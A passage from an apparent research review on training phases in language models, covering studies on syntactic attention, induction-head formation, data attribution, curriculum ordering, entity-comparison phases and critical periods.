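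They then removed the penalty at different steps. Removing it at step 3,000 made syntactic attention appear sooner and rise more sharply than in ordinary training. The final loss was also slightly lower, although that advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When they removed the penalty well after step 6,000, syntactic attention never rose suddenly. Removing it during the alternative transition produced the worst models on every measure.

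This is better evidence that a transition can affect later development, because the models were free to use syntactic attention once the penalty was gone. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after removing the penalty, so differences in recovery time don't explain it. However, the learning rate was rising until step 10,000, so models released at different steps also continued at different learning rates.

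### How much text the structure needs

In ordinary training, the number of steps and the amount of text a model has seen increase together. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training small BERT models on fixed collections of text of different sizes. They tested each run at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text. Models trained on small collections had little syntactic attention at that checkpoint. As collection size increased, syntactic attention appeared over a fairly narrow range of sizes.

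They also analysed a much simpler attention network, whose heads must find the one informative token in a sequence. Its test error depends on the ratio *N*/*D*, where *N* is the number of training sequences and *D* is the length of each token's vector. At certain values of this ratio, the trend in test error changes abruptly as heads begin to specialise in real features of the data. The derivation assumes very large networks and uses a method from physics that nobody has proved valid for this case, but its predictions matched simulations.

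When the features differ in strength, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data to learn each weaker one. A sequence of phases can therefore come from how much information the data contain about each feature, even without any peculiarity in the training process. In some settings, the heads diverge before they specialise, because each fits chance patterns in the sample. A researcher who looked only for differences between heads would date the start of the new phase too early.

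### The examples that build induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for individual training examples that cause a different transition, the formation of induction heads. They estimated how much giving each example slightly more weight in training would have strengthened a given head. They then retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, removing or duplicating the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total.

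Removing the influential examples from training delayed or weakened the development of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same to random examples had almost no effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML code or a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". But the models ended with similar induction scores whether they had seen more of these examples or fewer, so the changes affected when the transition happened but did not remove it.

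The examples that influenced the jump in induction scores were spread evenly over the stretch of training the researchers analysed, rather than arriving in a burst just when the scores jumped. In another test, the researchers replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400–1,500 with influential ones from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. All three sets worked better than random replacements. Induction scores still rose noticeably when the researchers excluded a random 95% of the examples in the window from training, leaving only about 50 sequences per step.

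Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs and that the transition follows once it has trained on enough text. The even spread rules out a burst of special data as the trigger, though it is unsurprising because Pythia's training text is shuffled. The replacement test shows that it hardly matters where in the training text an influential example comes from. It does not show that a model can use the example equally well at any time, because the model always trained on the replacements during the same 100 steps.

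### When an example helps and when it harms

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and varied when they gave extra weight to tokens that continued a repeated pattern. In each run, they multiplied the loss on those tokens by four during one window of 500 steps. All the runs had the same initial parameters and the same order of data. Without any extra weighting, induction heads formed at around step 7,000.

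Giving one kind of token extra weight during the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it made little difference to when they formed. From step 4,000 onwards, it made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. The same emphasis could therefore help or harm, depending on how far the model had developed. This is unusually direct evidence that the state of a network matters, but the researchers used only one set of initial weights, and nobody knows how much the best window would vary between seeds.

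They had predicted that influence would change in this way. Their measure compares the losses on two examples while the weights wander near a checkpoint. If the two losses tend to fall together, training on one example should help with the other. Suppose that the weights could be in either of two arrangements, with probabilities *π* and 1 − *π*. Part of the covariance between the losses is then

*π*(1 − *π*)*d*₁*d*₂,

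where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences in each example's average loss between the two arrangements. If both differences are 1, this part is 0.25 when the arrangements are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. Influence should therefore peak at a transition, and it should be most pronounced for the examples on which the two arrangements differ most. If one loss rises while the other falls, this part is negative.

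The idea worked well in a deep linear network that learned about animals and plants. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, "dog" made learning about sparrows harder. Leaving out examples for short periods had the largest effects at the predicted peaks.

In Pythia-14M, the influence between opening and closing brackets also changed sign early in training. The link to phases is weaker in this case because the formula describes a Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully worked out how such a learner relates to ordinary training.

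Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found slower changes in the helpfulness of training data over whole runs. They counted an example as helpful if it moved the weights towards their final values. In 18 Pythia and PolyPythias runs, literature tended to be more helpful early on, and science and technical text later. In Pythia-1.4B, examples that pushed the weights away from their final values made up about 0–1% of the total for most of the first 70,000 steps, but 8–10% near the end.

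These trends are evidence that an example's value changes during training, but they don't identify a boundary between phases. The estimates are also least reliable when early phases would occur. In a check on Pythia-70M, the correlation between estimated and exact influence was 0.62 around step 1,000 and 0.95 around step 100,000.

### Reordering the training text

If phases depend on what a model has seen so far, changing the order of the text might change the order of the phases. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same text, either in random order or sorted by the typical age at which people learn its words, by how common the words are, or by how varied its verbs are. They then fitted a single five-state hidden Markov model to 14 weight statistics from all the runs of the 14-million-weight model.

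The runs went through the same sequence of states under all four orderings of the text, but spent different amounts of time in each state. Runs on text sorted by word frequency stayed longer in the second state, while those on text sorted by age or verb variety stayed longer in the third. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that reordering the text changes what happens within phases and how long they last, but doesn't create new phases.

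That conclusion depends heavily on the method. As with *PolyPythias*, the states may be segments of a steady drift in the weights. Runs could then pass through them in the same sequence regardless of the order of the training text. The experiment gives no reason to think that one state leads to the next.

Another measurement in the same study did show a qualitative difference. In models with up to 160 million weights, when the text was in random order, the readout changed sharply late in training as its strength became concentrated in a few directions. The loss of these small models also got worse late in training. The sharp change did not occur with sorted text. Someone who tracked only the readout might therefore say that sorting had removed a phase, although the hidden Markov model found the same five states.

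The study can't show which property of the sorted text prevented the change. Sorting by word frequency, for example, also moved a lot of computer code to the start of training. Reversing the verb order removed much of its benefit for accuracy, but at the end of training the readout was still much less concentrated than with random order. The direction of sorting may therefore matter more for accuracy than for how concentrated the readout becomes.

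### A phase that models can skip

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that changing the data had a clearer effect on phases. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but France appears about three times as often in the training text. A model would answer "France" if it chose the more familiar name, or if it always chose the first name in the question.

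At each checkpoint, the researchers predicted the model's choices from how often it had seen each name, the order of the names in the question, and the true values. They then left out each factor in turn and named the phase after the one whose omission worsened the predictions most.

They trained models with 163 million weights on 1.1 billion tokens, in which between 0% and 1% of the text consisted of worked comparisons. At every share, name frequency mattered most at around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. What followed depended on the share:

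| Worked comparisons | After the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | The model settles into choosing by position |
| 0.1% | A position phase, then correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

Models don't need the position phase to learn correct comparison, because those with the most worked examples skipped it and learned sooner. They don't seem to need the frequency phase either. When Chan and colleagues made all the names about equally common, that phase nearly disappeared and correct comparison came earlier. In both phases, models seem to rely on an easy guess until they learn something better, whereas syntactic attention seems to help BERT reach the next step.

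These phases have some explanatory value because they have an identifiable cause in the data. A researcher who counts names in the training text can predict that a model in the frequency phase will wrongly answer "France". But the boundaries only mark where one influence overtakes another. Even late in training, the models did better when the right answer was the more common name. Making the names equally common also meant choosing different passages of text, which changed other features of the data.

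The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained only on natural text. At the first checkpoint of the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, name frequency mattered most in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value. The more common name is usually the wrong answer in those versions, so the model was not simply showing early knowledge of the facts.

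When asked which country is larger, the 32-billion-weight model began to compare correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-weight model after about 1 trillion. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights were still choosing by position at the end of the main stage of training. So not every model reaches the last phase in a training run of the usual length. The experiments with worked comparisons suggest that more relevant text might have brought the smaller models to that phase, but nobody has tested this at their size.

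### Critical periods

A critical period is a stretch of development in which an experience has a lasting effect that the same experience would not have later. BERT's failure to develop strong syntactic attention after a long penalty may be an example. Critical periods are hard to demonstrate in networks because the learning rate usually falls during training, so a late intervention may have less effect only because each step is smaller. Researchers also have to give each intervention the same strength, length and recovery time.

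The order in which a network learns things can have lasting effects even if its ability to change stays fixed. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models with a fixed ability to change kept traces of an early language, much as people do who were adopted from abroad as children. The paper argues that later learning builds on what was learned first, which makes the early learning hard to replace. It recommends treating this as the default explanation before assuming a temporary period of heightened sensitivity.

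But early training does not always have such effects. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) varied when the speech model HuBERT began training on a second language and when it stopped training on its first. The model's ability to distinguish speech sounds did not show the critical-period effects found in people. A lasting effect of early training therefore has to be demonstrated in each case, and finding one in a single model is weak evidence for a general early phase of sensitivity.

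Researchers can also miss a lasting effect by testing for it too soon. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models trained first on web text, then on text about music, and finally on instructions. Some were also trained on a little of the music text in the first stage. After the second stage, they performed about as well on music as the others. After the third, the two groups differed substantially, and the models with early exposure had often retained more.

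Developers may not need to know when a sensitive period ends. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) proposes mixing in small amounts of later data throughout the run, partly because the length of these periods is generally unknown. Models with very limited capacity needed this data in 20–30% of their updates to get the same relative benefit as larger models.

### The phase or one of its parts?

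When researchers suppress a transition and a later change disappears, that change may have depended on the whole transition or on a single component that forms during it. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tried to separate these two possibilities. People read a word more slowly when it is less predictable, so a language model's probabilities can help predict reading times. These predictions improve early in training but later get worse in many models, even as the loss keeps falling.

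In three of four reading-time datasets, the turning point came at about the same time as induction heads and syntactic attention formed. Changing the batch size in small GPT-2 models moved this transition, and the turning point moved with it. This supports a connection between the two, although batch size could have affected each separately.

Aoyama and Wilcox first switched off attention heads one at a time to see whether the specialised ones were making the predictions worse. They calculated 200 correlations between how specialised a head was and the effect of switching it off, across several models, checkpoints and sets of reading times. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and the correlations tended to have opposite signs in GPT-2 and Pythia.

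They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on either syntactic attention or copying. Models penalised for syntactic attention generally predicted reading times better at the end of training. On one collection of stories, a weak penalty stopped the usual decline and a strong one turned it into an improvement. Penalising copying had mixed effects. The researchers conclude that the transition changes how the model learns afterwards, and that the specialised heads do not directly cause the decline.

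The experiments don't fully support that distinction. When a researcher switches off a single head, others can take over, as Singh and colleagues found with induction heads. The penalty also stayed on throughout training, so the penalised models lacked both the specialised heads and the transition. A better test would let the heads form normally, then remove the whole group and continue training. If predictions of reading times still got worse, the lasting change would lie elsewhere in the network.

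Experiments that change the training data have a similar limit. When Chen, Luo and Pan used training data to speed up or delay the formation of induction heads, in-context learning changed in the same direction. They treat this as evidence that the heads cause the ability, but acknowledge that other factors may contribute. A model may also learn other ways to use earlier tokens from repetitive text, so changing the data does not isolate the heads' effect as well as changing the heads directly would.

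A component can even hurt performance early in training and help it later. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a task in which a model has to choose the correct name. At step 1,500, a GPT-2 model scored the correct name lower than the wrong one, and replacing an early block of the network improved the difference between the two scores by 1.12. In the mature model, the same kind of replacement worsened the difference by 4.08.

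The block is present at both checkpoints, so a list of the model's components would not be enough to explain its answers at step 1,500. The change could be in the block's weights or in the later layers that use its output. Putting the block from step 1,500 into the mature network would help show which. If the mature network still chose the right name, the early mistakes probably came from the layers around the block.
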